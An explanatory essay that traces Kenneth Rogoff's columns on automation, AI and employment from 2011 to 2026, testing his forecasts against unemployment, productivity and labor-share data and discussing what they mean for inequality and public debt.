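# Kenneth Rogoff's Project Syndicate columns on AI, automation and jobs

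## Rogoff and his position in 2011 and 2012: people will find other work

Kenneth Rogoff, born in 1953, is an American economist at Harvard University. He was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund from 2001 to 2003, and his best-known work, much of it with Carmen Reinhart, is on financial crises and government debt. He left high school at sixteen to play chess, finished second in the 1975 US Championship and became a grandmaster in 1978, some years after choosing economics over a playing career. For well over a decade he has also written newspaper columns about whether machines will take people's work. He was calm about the prospect in the early columns but not in the later ones.

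Rogoff has written for Project Syndicate since 2002. This non-profit organization distributes opinion pieces to newspapers, and a note under a reprint of his *Technology and Inequality* (2011) lists 466 member newspapers in 151 countries. Editors choose their own headlines, so one column can circulate under several titles. The National ran *Technology and Inequality* as *Threat we face from machines that do the thinking for us*, a much gloomier title than the text deserves. SHINE, in Shanghai, ran *King Ludd is Still Dead* (October 2012) as *Age of robots unlikely to spawn new Luddites*.

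Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by machines replacing workers faster than the workers find other jobs. The skill premium is the extra pay that highly skilled workers earn over less skilled ones. The labor share is the part of a country's income that workers receive as wages and benefits, while the rest goes to the owners of firms, machines, land and ideas.

Rogoff's 2011 column is about the skill premium. The labor share, which is easily confused with it, becomes a theme only in his later columns. The two can move in opposite directions, but they can also fall together. Suppose a firm takes in 100 dollars, pays an engineer 40 and a clerk 20, and leaves 40 for its owners. The engineer earns twice what the clerk does, and the labor share is 60 percent. If software takes over most of the engineer's work and the engineer's pay drops to 20, the skill premium disappears. If the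 owners keep the saving, the labor share also falls, to 40 percent.

### The 2011 column: costly skills attract substitutes

Rogoff accepted the usual view that technology and globalization had favored highly skilled workers in the preceding decades and pushed inequality to record levels. He called income inequality the biggest threat to social stability worldwide, and asked whether it would lead to populist governments and heavy redistribution. But he thought the trend might reverse itself, because firms gain more from finding ways to do without skilled workers as those workers cost more.

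Rogoff gave examples of computers that could already substitute for skilled people. Desktop chess programs had overtaken the best humans, and players were using them to cheat. The French federation had just suspended three of its top players for conspiring to do so. Schools ran essays through plagiarism software, and some studies found computer grading fairer and more consistent than an average teacher's. Expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgment, were gaining ground in medicine, law and finance. Rogoff concluded that many skills which seemed precious in 2011 would turn into commodities, things a buyer can get anywhere at much the same price. This might take many decades, or happen much faster if artificial intelligence drove the next wave of innovation. Skilled workers might lobby for laws to protect their jobs, but he expected them to have no more success than unskilled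 workers had, as long as trade stayed open. Cheap computer teaching of at least lower-level college courses could further narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled workers.

Rogoff's policy views were moderate. He wanted progressive taxes, respect for workers' rights and generous aid from rich countries, but he opposed radical intervention in markets in response to a trend that might not last.

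The incentive Rogoff described is real, but it doesn't make employers able to replace skilled workers. Skilled labor had been expensive for thirty years by 2011, and on Rogoff's own account technology had made it more expensive over that time. Machines would have to become more capable before they could replace these workers. Rogoff gives examples of how that might happen but no timetable beyond "many decades, or much faster," which is so broad that it is hard to get wrong.

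As evidence that high prices come back down, Rogoff drew on research with a Harvard colleague, Kenneth Froot. *The Law of One Price Over 700 Years* (Froot, Kim and Rogoff, 2019), a revision of a 1995 working paper, uses yearly prices for wheat, barley, oats, peas, butter, cheese and silver in England and Holland, some going back to 1273. The main question was whether the same good cost the same in both countries. Often it did not, and gaps above 20 percent were normal. The point relevant to the column is an aside, introduced with the word "parenthetically". Relative farm prices changed so little over the centuries that inventors may well focus on whatever has become expensive, "if only sporadically and only over very long time periods".

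That is weaker support than a reader of the column would expect. Rogoff wrote there of grains, metals and many other basic goods, but the only metal in the published data is silver. For goods priced in silver, Froot and colleagues could not rule out that prices drift without returning to a usual level. In 1990 grain was worth about 4.5 times as much silver as in 1273. Grain prices did return to their usual relation with one another. By the study's estimates, a jump in the price of English barley relative to wheat shrank by half in about eighteen months, which suggests the effect of the next harvest more than of invention. English butter and cheese, however, became more expensive relative to wheat by roughly 0.4 percent a year over the whole sample. The three economists connect this with the Baumol-Bowen effect, in which goods that take a lot of labor tend to become relatively expensive because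 productivity in making them grows slowly. If any of these goods resemble a skilled worker's time, the labor-intensive ones do, and their prices kept rising relative to wheat.

Rogoff granted that people are not goods, but held that the same principles apply. They do for the buyer, but the seller's position is different. A farmer who gets a poor price for barley can sow something else next spring, whereas someone who spent ten years learning a profession cannot get those years back, and "very long time periods" may be longer than a career. A skill premium can also shrink without machines, because high pay draws more people into training. Grain price histories do not show whether machines or training shrank a premium, or whether the savings end up with other workers, customers or owners.

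### King Ludd and the horses

Fifteen months later Rogoff wrote directly about jobs in a column that SHINE reprinted. Its title refers to Ned Ludd, the supposed leader of the Nottingham textile workers who wrecked knitting machines in the early nineteenth century. Rogoff wrote that fear of mass unemployment had come back repeatedly since then, and that neoclassical economists had answered that people would find other jobs, perhaps after a long and painful adjustment. He judged that the economists had been largely right. Two hundred years of invention had raised living standards in much of the world without a sharply rising trend in unemployment.

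He also acknowledged that change had sped up. He wrote that Chinese factory managers were already looking at robots as wages rose, and that online shopping would eliminate a vast number of retail jobs. From back-of-the-envelope calculations, which the column does not show, he estimated that technology could easily eliminate 5 to 10 million jobs a year worldwide. That is between 0.15 and 0.3 percent of a world labor force of somewhat more than 3 billion. The same loss would have been far more serious in a single country. The US labor force was 155.6 million in October 2012, with 12.1 million out of work, according to Rhode Island Department of Labor and Training's *United States Labor Force Statistics* (2026). Worldwide, even the upper figure is small enough for growing economies to absorb, provided new jobs keep appearing. If none did, ten years of such losses would add up to 50 to 100 million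 people.

The economist Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel Prize in 1973, had denied that new jobs must keep appearing. Rogoff cited a 1983 article by Leontief without naming it. It could be either *Technological Advance, Economic Growth, and the Distribution of Income* (1983) or Leontief's chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). The chapter, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, is a better argument than the one-line version about horses and the glue factory.

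Leontief agreed with the optimists about the past. Steam engines replaced muscle but needed people to guide them, so demand for mental work rose, and real wages rose with it. Computers replace the mental work. Any worker who follows specific instructions can in principle be replaced, and Leontief saw no law of economics that guarantees such a worker another job, just as none guaranteed horses other work when tractors arrived. Lower wages would only delay the replacement. Farmers could have kept horses a little longer by cutting their oats, but tractors kept improving, and oats can only be cut so far before a horse starves. Leontief expected the growth of service industries to hide the process for a time, since people spend more on services as they get richer, until services made up most of output and the shift slowed. He also expected labor's share of national income to fall, which puts him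 closer to Rogoff's later position than to the one Rogoff held in 2012.

Leontief also thought unemployment had not risen in the past partly because people worked less. His *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) shows the average manufacturing week falling from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, then barely changing, to 41.8 hours in 1977. He called the earlier decline voluntary technological unemployment, which workers took as leisure because their pay was rising, and feared that an involuntary kind would follow. Rogoff also mentions shorter hours, as one of the benefits of progress. If Leontief was right, they also helped keep unemployment from rising, so two centuries of history give less assurance about new jobs than they seem to.

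Rogoff closed his column with the words "Humans are not horsies." Leontief had written almost the same sentence in 1979, but on different grounds, that human beings can reason and vote. He joked in 1983 that if the 20 million redundant horses had been able to vote, Congress would have found the money to put them out to pasture. Leontief proposed shorter working hours, with transfers to make up the lost income, whereas Rogoff in 2012 relied on the market.

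### What chess teachers can prove

Rogoff's main example was professional chess, his own former career. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and sponsors soon asked why they should pay millions for a match between humans. By 2012 the top few players still earned a very good living, though less than at the peak. Second-tier players earned much less from tournaments and exhibitions than in the 1970s, after adjusting for inflation. Yet far more people lived off chess than ever before, because thousands now earned good incomes teaching children, whereas only a few hundred players could make a living as professionals before Deep Blue. Good teachers in many US cities charged $100 to $150 an hour or more, so twenty paid hours a week would bring in a six-figure annual income. Rogoff told of a grandmaster who had sworn never to teach children "how horsey moves"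 but now did so and earned more than he ever had at tournaments.

The SHINE text gives no source for its numbers, and Rogoff himself says he has vastly oversimplified. If the numbers are right, they show that paid work in an occupation can grow, in a way few people foresaw, even when machines have surpassed humans at its central skill.

Chess is an unusual trade, so it is a poor guide to how often this happens elsewhere. Spectators pay to see people compete, and parents pay for lessons partly, Rogoff thought, to keep their children away from video games. A better machine supplies neither of those things. But if software can process a company's invoices more cheaply and just as well, the clerk has nothing else to sell to that company. Chess also has rules against using computers, which led to the French suspensions in Rogoff's 2011 column, while companies are free to use accounting software.

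Some of the new demand came from governments, since Armenia and Moldova had passed laws to have chess taught in schools. Chess teachers also depend on other people's wages. A few thousand displaced players can earn a living teaching the children of lawyers and accountants, but this becomes harder if the lawyers and accountants need teaching work too. The example applies best to nursing, coaching, live performance and other work where the customer wants a person, and it offers very little reassurance about routine office work.

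### The forecast against the unemployment rate

Rogoff saw nothing to suggest "a massive upward shift in unemployment over the next few decades". He thought some increase was likely, especially in Europe with its rigid labor markets, and warned that the past two centuries are an uncertain guide to the next two. He blamed the high unemployment of 2012 mainly on the financial crisis and expected unemployment to recede.

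In the United States it did. The rates below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), except the last month's, which comes from the bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026).

| Month | US unemployment rate | |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | 7.8% | Rogoff's column appears |
| September 2015 | 5.0% | |
| February 2020 | 3.5% | before the pandemic |
| April 2020 | 14.8% | pandemic closures |
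| April 2023 | 3.4% | lowest since the column |
| November 2025 | 4.5% | highest since October 2021 |
| November 2026 | 4.0% | latest month |

The one massive jump in unemployment was not caused by machines, and it ended within two years. So far the forecast is right for the US, and Leontief's fears look premature. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) notes that US unemployment was above 10 percent when Leontief wrote about automation in September 1982, and that it has been at 5.5 percent or lower for several long stretches since. It adds that the trouble instead took the form of worker dislocation and unequal wages.

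The unemployment rate is an easy test to pass, though, because it counts only people who are looking for work. Porter (2016), in *Jobs threatened by machines*, cites the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers as saying that one in 20 American men aged 25 to 54 was not working in the 1960s, compared with three in 20 by the mid-2010s. Most of those men would not appear in the table. The latest figures have a similar weakness. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, points out that the rate fell in November because people left the labor force, which shrank by 1 million in a year. Over that year the number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000, and the number with jobs also fell slightly. There is little sign that people left for lack of jobs, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 328,000 who had stopped looking because they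 believed there was no work for them. Retirement or lower immigration could produce the same totals.

Fourteen years is also less than a few decades, and for the first ten the machines could do little office work. The unemployment rate was 3.6 percent in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Four years later it is 0.4 points higher, which is too small a change to support a conclusion about the economy as a whole. There could still be larger job losses in particular occupations and among younger workers.

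## From the mid-2010s to 2024: automation in Asia, faster growth and a falling labor share

In *Malthus, Marx and modern growth* (March 2014), Rogoff called the fall in labor's share of income "disconcerting", but otherwise stayed close to his optimism of 2012. Thomas Malthus had expected mass starvation, and Karl Marx had expected capitalism to impoverish workers. Rogoff thought both had been spectacularly wrong, and that each generation in the rich countries would probably still live better than the last. A falling labor share is compatible with that if total income grows fast enough. For example, if the share drops from 65 to 60 percent while income per head rises by a third, labor income per head still rises by 23 percent.

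However, Rogoff now gave politics more of the credit for past progress. "Periodic political rebalancing, sometimes peaceful, sometimes not" had spread the gains. He no longer assumed that voters would see the economy as fair, and he proposed better adult education and more redistribution through taxes. He also wanted more immigration and more women and retirees in work to make up for slow population growth, so he evidently did not expect work to run out soon.

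### Why the labor share might keep falling

Two months later, Rogoff reviewed Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* in *Where is the inequality problem?* (May 2014). He accepted the finding of Chicago economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman that the labor share had been declining worldwide since the 1970s. He argued that whether the decline would continue depended on its cause.

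One possible cause was the entry of hundreds of millions of Asian workers into world trade. Robert Solow's growth model, the standard textbook account of how saving and investment raise output, predicts that wages will recover after such a shock. At first, more workers share the same machines, so wages fall and the return on machines rises. That higher return attracts investment until each worker has as much equipment as before, which brings wages back up. In a common version of the model, where a third of income goes to capital, doubling the workforce without adding machines cuts the wage by about a fifth, and doubling the machines as well restores it.

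That version explains low wages but not a falling labor share, because it keeps labor's share at two thirds of income throughout. For the share to fall and then recover, machines and workers have to be poor substitutes for each other, a condition Rogoff did not discuss. The owners of machines can then claim a larger part of income while machines are scarce.

The other possible cause was automation, which Rogoff expected to keep putting pressure on the labor share. Investment does not restore wages in the same way if firms are buying machines that do workers' tasks. He did not say which cause mattered more.

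Piketty wanted a global wealth tax and a top income tax rate of 80 percent. Rogoff thought the wealth tax was unenforceable and the income tax rate would harm growth. He preferred a flat tax on consumption with a large deductible. With a 20 percent rate and a $50,000 deductible, for example, a household that spends $60,000 pays about 3 percent of its spending in tax, and one that spends $1 million pays 19 percent. He returned to the idea in *The Benefits of a Progressive Consumption Tax* (2019), where he wrote that wealth inequality was "rising inexorably".

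Rogoff also complained that Piketty's readers looked only at rich countries. Over the preceding decades, several billion people, most of them in Asia, had escaped desperate poverty, which he counted as one of capitalism's great successes. Much of this progress had come from the kind of factory work that robots might take over.

### India, China and the jobs they need

In August 2017 Rogoff told Americans and Europeans who feared for their jobs to look at Asia, where the problem was far bigger. The column circulated as *Protectionism Will Not Protect Jobs Anywhere* and as *Populist Trade Policies will not Protect Jobs Anywhere in the World* (2017). More than ten million Indians a year were moving from the countryside to the cities, where they often could not find work even as tea sellers (chaiwalas). China was also trying to bring ten million people a year into its cities. Rogoff reckoned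 that the two countries together had to create at least 20 million jobs a year, compared with two million in the United States. In 2012 he had thought technology could eliminate a quarter to half that 20 million worldwide each year. The 20 million figure is rough because it looks like the sum of the two migrations, but some migrants are children, and young people who grew up in the cities also need jobs.

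Japan, and later China, grew rich by moving people into factories that made goods for export. This only works if companies want many low-paid workers with little training. Rogoff asked what would happen to India if automation made most of these jobs obsolete over the next couple of decades. Services, which employ 80 percent of workers in advanced economies, were not a safe alternative. Automated calling systems had already replaced a substantial part of the phone center business, and computers were taking over many routine programming jobs. China was also losing work to countries with lower wages, such as Vietnam and Sri Lanka.

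Estimates for rich countries were modest at the time. Porter cites a May 2016 paper from the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development that put only 9 percent of American workers at high risk of replacement, because even the most exposed occupations include tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with customers in person. Based on the size of the US labor force in 2012, that is about 14 million people, while India alone had to find work for ten million new workers every year.

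Job losses from automation are also harder to see in a poor country. If an American company installs robots and lays people off, the layoffs show up in the statistics. In India, automation can instead mean that a factory is never built. Few poor Indians can afford to go without work, so they sell tea or return to the family farm, and the unemployment rate hardly changes. Rogoff gave no figures for how many Asian factory jobs robots had already replaced. Some of his evidence suggests that factories still relied on workers, since companies that moved from China to Vietnam were looking for cheap labor.

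### Foxconn and the case against tariffs

Politicians in rich countries were meanwhile trying to bring factories back. Rogoff's example was Foxconn, a Taiwanese company and major supplier to Apple, which had just promised to invest $10 billion in Wisconsin and create 13,000 jobs. He called the jobs a drop in the bucket. India and China need 20 million new jobs a year, or about 13,000 every six hours.

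Foxconn never created most of the 13,000 jobs it had promised. Wisconsin had offered support of up to $4.8 billion, or about $370,000 per job. Fortune (2022) reports that in 2021 the state cut its tax incentives to $80 million, and Foxconn reduced its commitments to $672 million of investment and 1,454 jobs by 2025. The Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation (WEDC) verified 1,242 jobs at the end of 2024, less than a tenth of the original number. By then the village had agreed to let Microsoft buy more than 1,000 acres once meant for Foxconn, according to Wisconsin Public Radio.

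Foxconn now plans to add 1,374 jobs over four years to meet demand for data infrastructure, as Area Development's *Foxconn Expands Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, Manufacturing Operations* (2025) reports. If it adds them all, the total will be about a fifth of what the company first promised. Rogoff was right to expect little from such projects, but the shortfall is not evidence that robots took the jobs, because Foxconn abandoned its original plans.

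Rogoff granted that some trade measures are fair, such as those against Chinese steel plants that switch off their pollution controls to save money and dump the surplus abroad. But he thought governments rarely limit themselves to such cases, and that well-connected companies gain while consumers pay higher prices. Many US imports from Mexico contain American parts, so high tariffs might destroy as many jobs in the US as in Mexico. Tariffs also do little to keep service work from going abroad. American firms could already get programming or data transcription done at third-world wages on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site where buyers hire people for small online tasks. Tariffs also don't stop the owners of protected factories from buying robots.

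### A large population as a burden

In *Will China really supplant US economic hegemony?* (April 2018), Rogoff asked how automation would affect China's place in the world. Many economists expected China to overtake the United States because it had four times as many people, but many of them also worried that robots and artificial intelligence would eventually take most jobs. Rogoff pointed out that these beliefs are hard to reconcile, because a huge workforce is no great advantage if machines do the work.

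A large population could even be a burden, since people need an income whether or not they produce anything. Imagine two countries whose machines each make $10 trillion of goods a year with hardly any workers. One has 300 million people and the other 1.2 billion. If each country spends $8,000 per person on basic living costs, the small one has $7.6 trillion left for research, armed forces and everything else, and the large one has $0.4 trillion. Rogoff added that China's population was aging fast, and that its government also had to control what people read online. Both the United States and China faced the problem of redistributing income when a few people own the new ideas and technology, but China also had to find a new role as an exporter.

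The example works only because the two countries own the same machines. A country with four times as many people may also have four times as many engineers and savers, and so build more machines. The point about aging is also doubtful. A month earlier, Rogoff had written that machines that replace workers would help rich countries with slow-growing workforces. Such machines could help an aging China in the same way.

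Rogoff thought China still depended mostly on Western technology and that central control might keep it from taking the lead. Brad DeLong, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed in Equitable Growth's *To What Extent Is Shenzhen Already the Leading Global Microscale Hardware Community* (May 2018). He thought Shenzhen was at least as much a global center of innovation in small high-tech devices, and in ways of manufacturing them, as anywhere else. He was less sure how far this went, and called for a study of whether Shenzhen was already more than "the great assembler".

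If DeLong was right, Rogoff's doubts about Chinese leadership are much less convincing. His worry about jobs still applies, because Chinese robots can replace Chinese workers as well as American robots can. But the government in Beijing can tax the owners of Chinese robots and pass the money on, which is much harder when the owners are in California.

### Education as a remedy

In his 2017 column, Rogoff recommended responding to both automation and trade with better infrastructure, stronger redistribution through taxes and transfers, and wholesale changes in adult education, mainly through online learning. Infrastructure helps a country compete for factories, as China's supply chains had shown, but it does little for employment if the factories need few people. Adult education had been among his recommendations since at least 2014, and he gave more thought to how it might work than he did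 for the other two.

In *When Will Tech Disrupt Higher Education?* (2018), Rogoff asked why each American college gives its own introductory lectures, often to 500 students or more. He suggested that students could instead watch recordings of the best lecturers and use class time for discussion and exercises. This would eliminate academic jobs, but he thought the benefits to jobs everywhere else could be enormous. In *An economist explains how COVID-19 will impact universities* (July 2020), written after the pandemic had forced universities online, he gave an economic reason why this change had been slow. A good recorded course is expensive to make and easy to copy, so it is hard to charge enough to cover the cost. He suggested that the US government pay for introductory courses in subjects such as mathematics, computer science, physics and accounting, and perhaps for adult courses too. Workers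 who had to retrain would then get better teaching for less money.

The other obstacle was the professors, who largely run the universities and have little wish to reduce demand for their own services. In 2011 Rogoff had expected skilled workers who lobbied for protection to fail, but his own profession had been succeeding in protecting itself for decades. He recalled being convinced as a graduate student, forty years before the pandemic, that video would reshape university teaching.

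Cheap courses help a displaced worker only if they lead to a job that a machine will not soon do. Rogoff wrote in 2017 that computers were taking routine programming jobs, yet in 2020 he wanted the government to fund computer science, among other subjects. Someone who retrains at fifty also needs money to live on in the meantime and an employer willing to hire a beginner of that age. Rogoff's transfers could cover the living costs. He offered no evidence in these columns that retraining gets people back to their old pay.

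### The 2018 productivity forecast

*Economists vs. Scientists on Long-Term Growth*, published on March 2, 2018, contains Rogoff's most testable claim of these years, that productivity growth could well rise significantly within five years. Most economic forecasters expected artificial intelligence to make little difference to long-run growth, while many scientists, especially young ones, believed that knowledge was advancing as fast as ever. Rogoff was impressed by a program from the AI company DeepMind that had taught itself chess, which he called a quantum leap. He made his prediction despite noting that neither group has a great record of long-term forecasting.

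Rogoff divided economic growth into three parts: a larger labor force, more investment, and productivity, meaning the output that a given amount of inputs yields. Economists usually add them up like this:

growth of output = growth of productivity + capital share × growth of capital + labor share × growth of labor

With a labor share of 60 percent, 2 percent more capital adds 0.8 percent to output, and 1 percent more labor adds 0.6 percent. Growth in capital, labor and productivity had all been dismal in the advanced economies for ten to fifteen years. US productivity growth had fallen by about half since the technology boom of the mid-1990s.

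Rogoff expected the after-effects of the 2008 financial crisis to fade. Faster world growth would encourage firms to invest in new equipment, which would bring new technology. Some of that technology would replace workers, which he welcomed in this case because the workforce was growing so slowly. He was less optimistic about who would benefit, describing the period as one of rising inequality and a falling labor share, and he wanted governments to redistribute more. He concluded that "we may come to regret the growth we get" if the scientists are right.

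Rogoff compared AI with railroads and electricity to explain why AI had done so little for growth up to then. Businesses can take a very long time to rethink how they produce things. Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else. The larger gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. The comparison is a good reason to expect AI to matter eventually, but it gives little reason to expect that within five years.

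In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, published the same day as Rogoff's column, DeLong concluded from much the same history that change would come more slowly. He wrote that a technology exists for a generation before leading firms apply it well, and that another generation passes before the whole economy feels the effect. Hero of Alexandria's ancient steam device was a demonstration, not a useful engine. DeLong thought that the AI of 2018 consisted of hype, pattern recognition and voice interfaces for searching databases, and that the last two would not show up in aggregate productivity statistics for at least a decade.

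A month later, Rogoff made a more careful forecast than the one in his column, and it was close to DeLong's. In an interview, *Growth, Inequality, Financial Crises, and the Future of Money* (2018), he expected productivity growth to regain some lost ground over the next decade as the effects of the crisis wore off. He expected AI and robotics to play a major role "beyond that", with uncertain timing.

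US productivity growth did pick up. Output per hour in business outside farming rose by a little over 1 percent a year between 2013 and 2018, and by nearly 2 percent a year between 2018 and 2023. About half of the gain between 2018 and 2023 came in 2020. The pandemic hit low-income service workers especially hard, as Rogoff noted that November, and when many low-paid jobs drop out of the average, output per hour rises even if no remaining worker produces more. Most of those workers had jobs again by 2023, so the five-year figure is less distorted than the 2020 figure. Output per hour also rises more easily than productivity as Rogoff defined it, because it goes up whenever firms buy more equipment per worker.

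AI can hardly have caused that pickup, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only about three months before Rogoff's five years ran out. Rogoff was right about the direction of productivity growth, at least in the United States, and he had claimed only that AI was "perhaps starting to gain traction".

DeLong's ten-year productivity forecast runs until 2028. Productivity growth was well over 2 percent in 2024, but a national average does not show how much of this came from AI. DeLong was too pessimistic about the technology itself. He had written that science-fiction AI was as far off as ever, but less than five years later ordinary people were talking with computers on almost any subject. His forecast was about older tools, so a visible productivity gain from language models before 2028 would not strictly refute it, but it would count against his rule that a new technology needs two generations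 to affect the whole economy.

### Early 2024: tens of millions of workers

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, executives and policymakers told Rogoff they were optimistic, some because they expected AI to bring a surge in productivity. In *Kenneth Rogoff explains why the celebratory mood of CEOs and political leaders* (2024), he argued that the optimism was premature because of China's property slump, protectionism, government debt and war, but he did not dispute their expectations for AI.

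That March, in *Why the US Stock Market Rally Cannot Last* (2024), he wrote that investors were partly counting on AI to escape regulation, even though it might displace "tens of millions of workers", destabilize politics and distort public debate. He gave no country, period or calculation for the number. It is no higher than his 2012 estimate of 50 to 100 million if he meant the whole world over ten years, but enormous if he meant the United States. In 2012 he had expected the market to absorb such losses, but now he listed them among the reasons to regulate.

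Rogoff used financial regulation as his model for regulating AI. The rules that governments imposed after 2008 made banks less efficient but helped them survive the pandemic. The comparison is less useful for job losses than for some of the other dangers he listed. Banks can hold more capital against losses, but there is no obvious equivalent for an AI company whose products eliminate other people's jobs, and Rogoff did not propose a rule to protect those jobs. He also warned that the AI industry might become powerful enough to block any regulation, as the banks had before the financial crisis.

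## October 2025 to April 2026: displaced office workers, the labor share and public debt

In *Will AI pay off the West's debts?* (October 2025), Rogoff asked whether AI would make rich countries so much richer that they could stop worrying about their deficits. He still believed that AI would eventually end their slow growth, but he expected obstacles such as shortages of electricity and skilled AI workers. He thought most of the resistance would come from "hundreds of millions of displaced white-collar workers". Anyone who works with a computer was vulnerable, he wrote, and AI already seemed to be eliminating jobs for younger workers. He called it "sheer fantasy" that a handful of firms could replace a large part of the workforce without massive political upheaval, and he considered unrest "all but guaranteed" barring an authoritarian turn.

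This number is much bigger than any in his earlier columns. At the upper rate he estimated in 2012, 10 million jobs a year worldwide, losing 200 million would take twenty years. Rogoff didn't give a time period or show a calculation. He also didn't say whether displaced workers are those who have to change jobs or those who can't find another one. The figure can't refer to the United States alone, because the country has fewer than 200 million workers.

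Rogoff expected displaced office workers to become a political cause, as manufacturing workers are today and farm workers were in the 1960s and 1970s. In 2012 he had used the history of mechanization to argue that people find other work, but now he used it as a record of political backlash. Both readings can be true, since a country can have low unemployment while people who lost factory jobs vote against whoever is in power. In Oliver Wyman Forum's *Economist Sees Warning Signs Amid The Stock Market Rally* (2025), an interview from a month before the column, he predicted that AI would soon affect the labor force more than globalization had. He blamed globalization for "populists all over the world" and expected AI to lead to more policies that harm growth. Like Leontief, he now expected voters to intervene, but he feared what they would choose, which is why unrest matters in a column about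 debt.

His comparison, made in a single sentence, is doubtful for the farm workers but works better for the factory workers. The best-known American farm workers' campaign of that period, the grape strike and boycott led by Cesar Chavez, was mainly about pay and union recognition, not machines.

Rogoff's next column on AI and the economy, *Kenneth Rogoff highlights the risks created by policy uncertainty, geopolitical instability* (January 2026), was about markets. It adds nothing on jobs beyond an aside that AI is full of promise "at least for firms, if not always for workers". Rogoff wrote that investors were struggling to assess what AI would do to profits, and that the odds of a crash within a few years were uncomfortably high. This weakens his October argument that the stock market was booming precisely because firms expected labor costs to shrink, since share prices are poor evidence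 about future wages if they can be that wrong.

### The April 2026 column

Rogoff returned to public debt in *Will AI Solve Rich Countries' Debt Woes?* (April 2026). He thought AI would more likely make deficits worse before it made them better, though he granted that the optimists could be right. Tax revenue would probably grow more slowly than output. Even if it kept up, politicians might spend more, since rich countries' leaders could already have managed public finances better if they had wanted to.

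He also wrote that many people feared a sharp rise in unemployment as firms shed office workers. To those who dismissed such warnings as "doomist", he replied that many top AI researchers shared them, including independent experts with nothing to sell, though he named none of them. The best-known warning comes from Dario Amodei, who does have a product to sell as head of the AI company Anthropic. Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes him as saying that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. AI researchers are well placed to judge what the systems will be able to do, but they have no special knowledge of how fast companies will reorganize around them. Rogoff had pointed out in 2018 that factory owners took decades to reorganize around electric motors.

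Rogoff then set out the main argument against his own position. On this view, many goods, and especially services, will still need a lot of human work, and people will be very well paid for whatever machines can't do. If software cuts the cost of drafting a contract to almost nothing, for example, more people can afford a lawyer to negotiate one, and the lawyer's time becomes the scarce part of the service.

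"This, too, might be right," he wrote, but he doubted that workers would be able and willing to adapt quickly enough. He thought office workers might be more flexible than the factory workers who lost their jobs in recent decades, but that the change could also come faster than any before it. His disagreement with the optimists, and with his own 2012 column, was now mostly about speed.

The April column is more cautious than the October one. Rogoff gave no estimate of the number of displaced workers and no longer called unrest nearly certain. But he extended the argument to India, where in 2017 he had worried about factories and phone centers. He now considered the country's exports of office services "acutely vulnerable" because AI could cost even less than Indian staff. He also reasoned that if the United States leads in AI, it will probably be among the first to suffer the job losses.

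### How a lower labor share can weaken public revenue

Rogoff expected AI to raise capital's share of income and lower labor's, a trend he had already noted in 2018. This shift matters for the budget because governments find capital harder to tax than labor. Capital's owners tend to be few and politically powerful, and they can move it abroad. The numbers below are invented to show how the shift affects the budget.

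| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 120 |
| Labor income | 60 | 60 |
| Capital income | 40 | 60 |
| Tax on labor income, at 30% | 18 | 18 |
| Tax on capital income, at 15% | 6 | 9 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 27 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 24% | 22.5% |

All the growth goes to capital, so the government collects only 15 percent of it. Raising the capital tax to 18 percent would restore revenue to 24 percent of output. With these two tax rates, the government loses revenue equal to 0.15 percent of output for each percentage point that shifts from labor to capital. If the rates were equal, the shift would not reduce revenue.

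Revenue still rises in the example, from 24 to 27. Labor income would have to fall by a third, to 40, to keep revenue at 24. Whether the deficit grows therefore depends on spending. If spending stays at 26, a deficit of 2 becomes a surplus of 1. If spending grows as fast as output, to 31.2, the deficit rises from 2 percent of output to 3.5 percent.

Rogoff had reasons to expect more spending, including an aging electorate, defense and the disruption itself. But some costs would grow more slowly than output, because public salaries and many pensions follow wages, and total wages do not grow in the example. His conclusion depends on both a shift of income toward capital and a government that lets spending rise. It also assumes that the tax system stays the same, though a government could tax capital or consumption more heavily.

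Low taxes on capital may also encourage the shift. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson calls US tax policy "very skewed toward favoring capital versus labor" and argues that it steers managers toward replacing workers with machines.

### The US labor share is at a record low

The labor share has fallen since Rogoff's October column. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a preliminary figure of 53.0 percent of output in nonfarm business for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share a year earlier was first published as 53.8 percent, which Fortune (2026) reported as a record low at the time. The bureau's index, published in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), implies a drop of about 0.9 percentage points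 over the year. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that, across the whole economy, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income.

At least half of the decline happened before ChatGPT existed, too early for AI to have caused it. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) cites Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr as saying that the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. It had dropped to about 56.5 percent by 2017, according to the bureau's index.

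The latest drop in labor's share also came without a fall in total hours worked, which rose slightly over the year to the third quarter. Output per hour rose by 2.1 percent over that year, and real hourly pay by only 1.0 percent. Labor's share falls whenever pay grows more slowly than output per hour, even if nobody loses a job. Rogoff's forecast about the labor share could therefore come true even if the mass displacement does not happen.

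So far, the budget effect would be modest. If the whole economy had followed the business figures, the decline since 2017 would have cost about half a percent of output at the tax rates in the example.

### Fewer jobs for young workers, but no general loss

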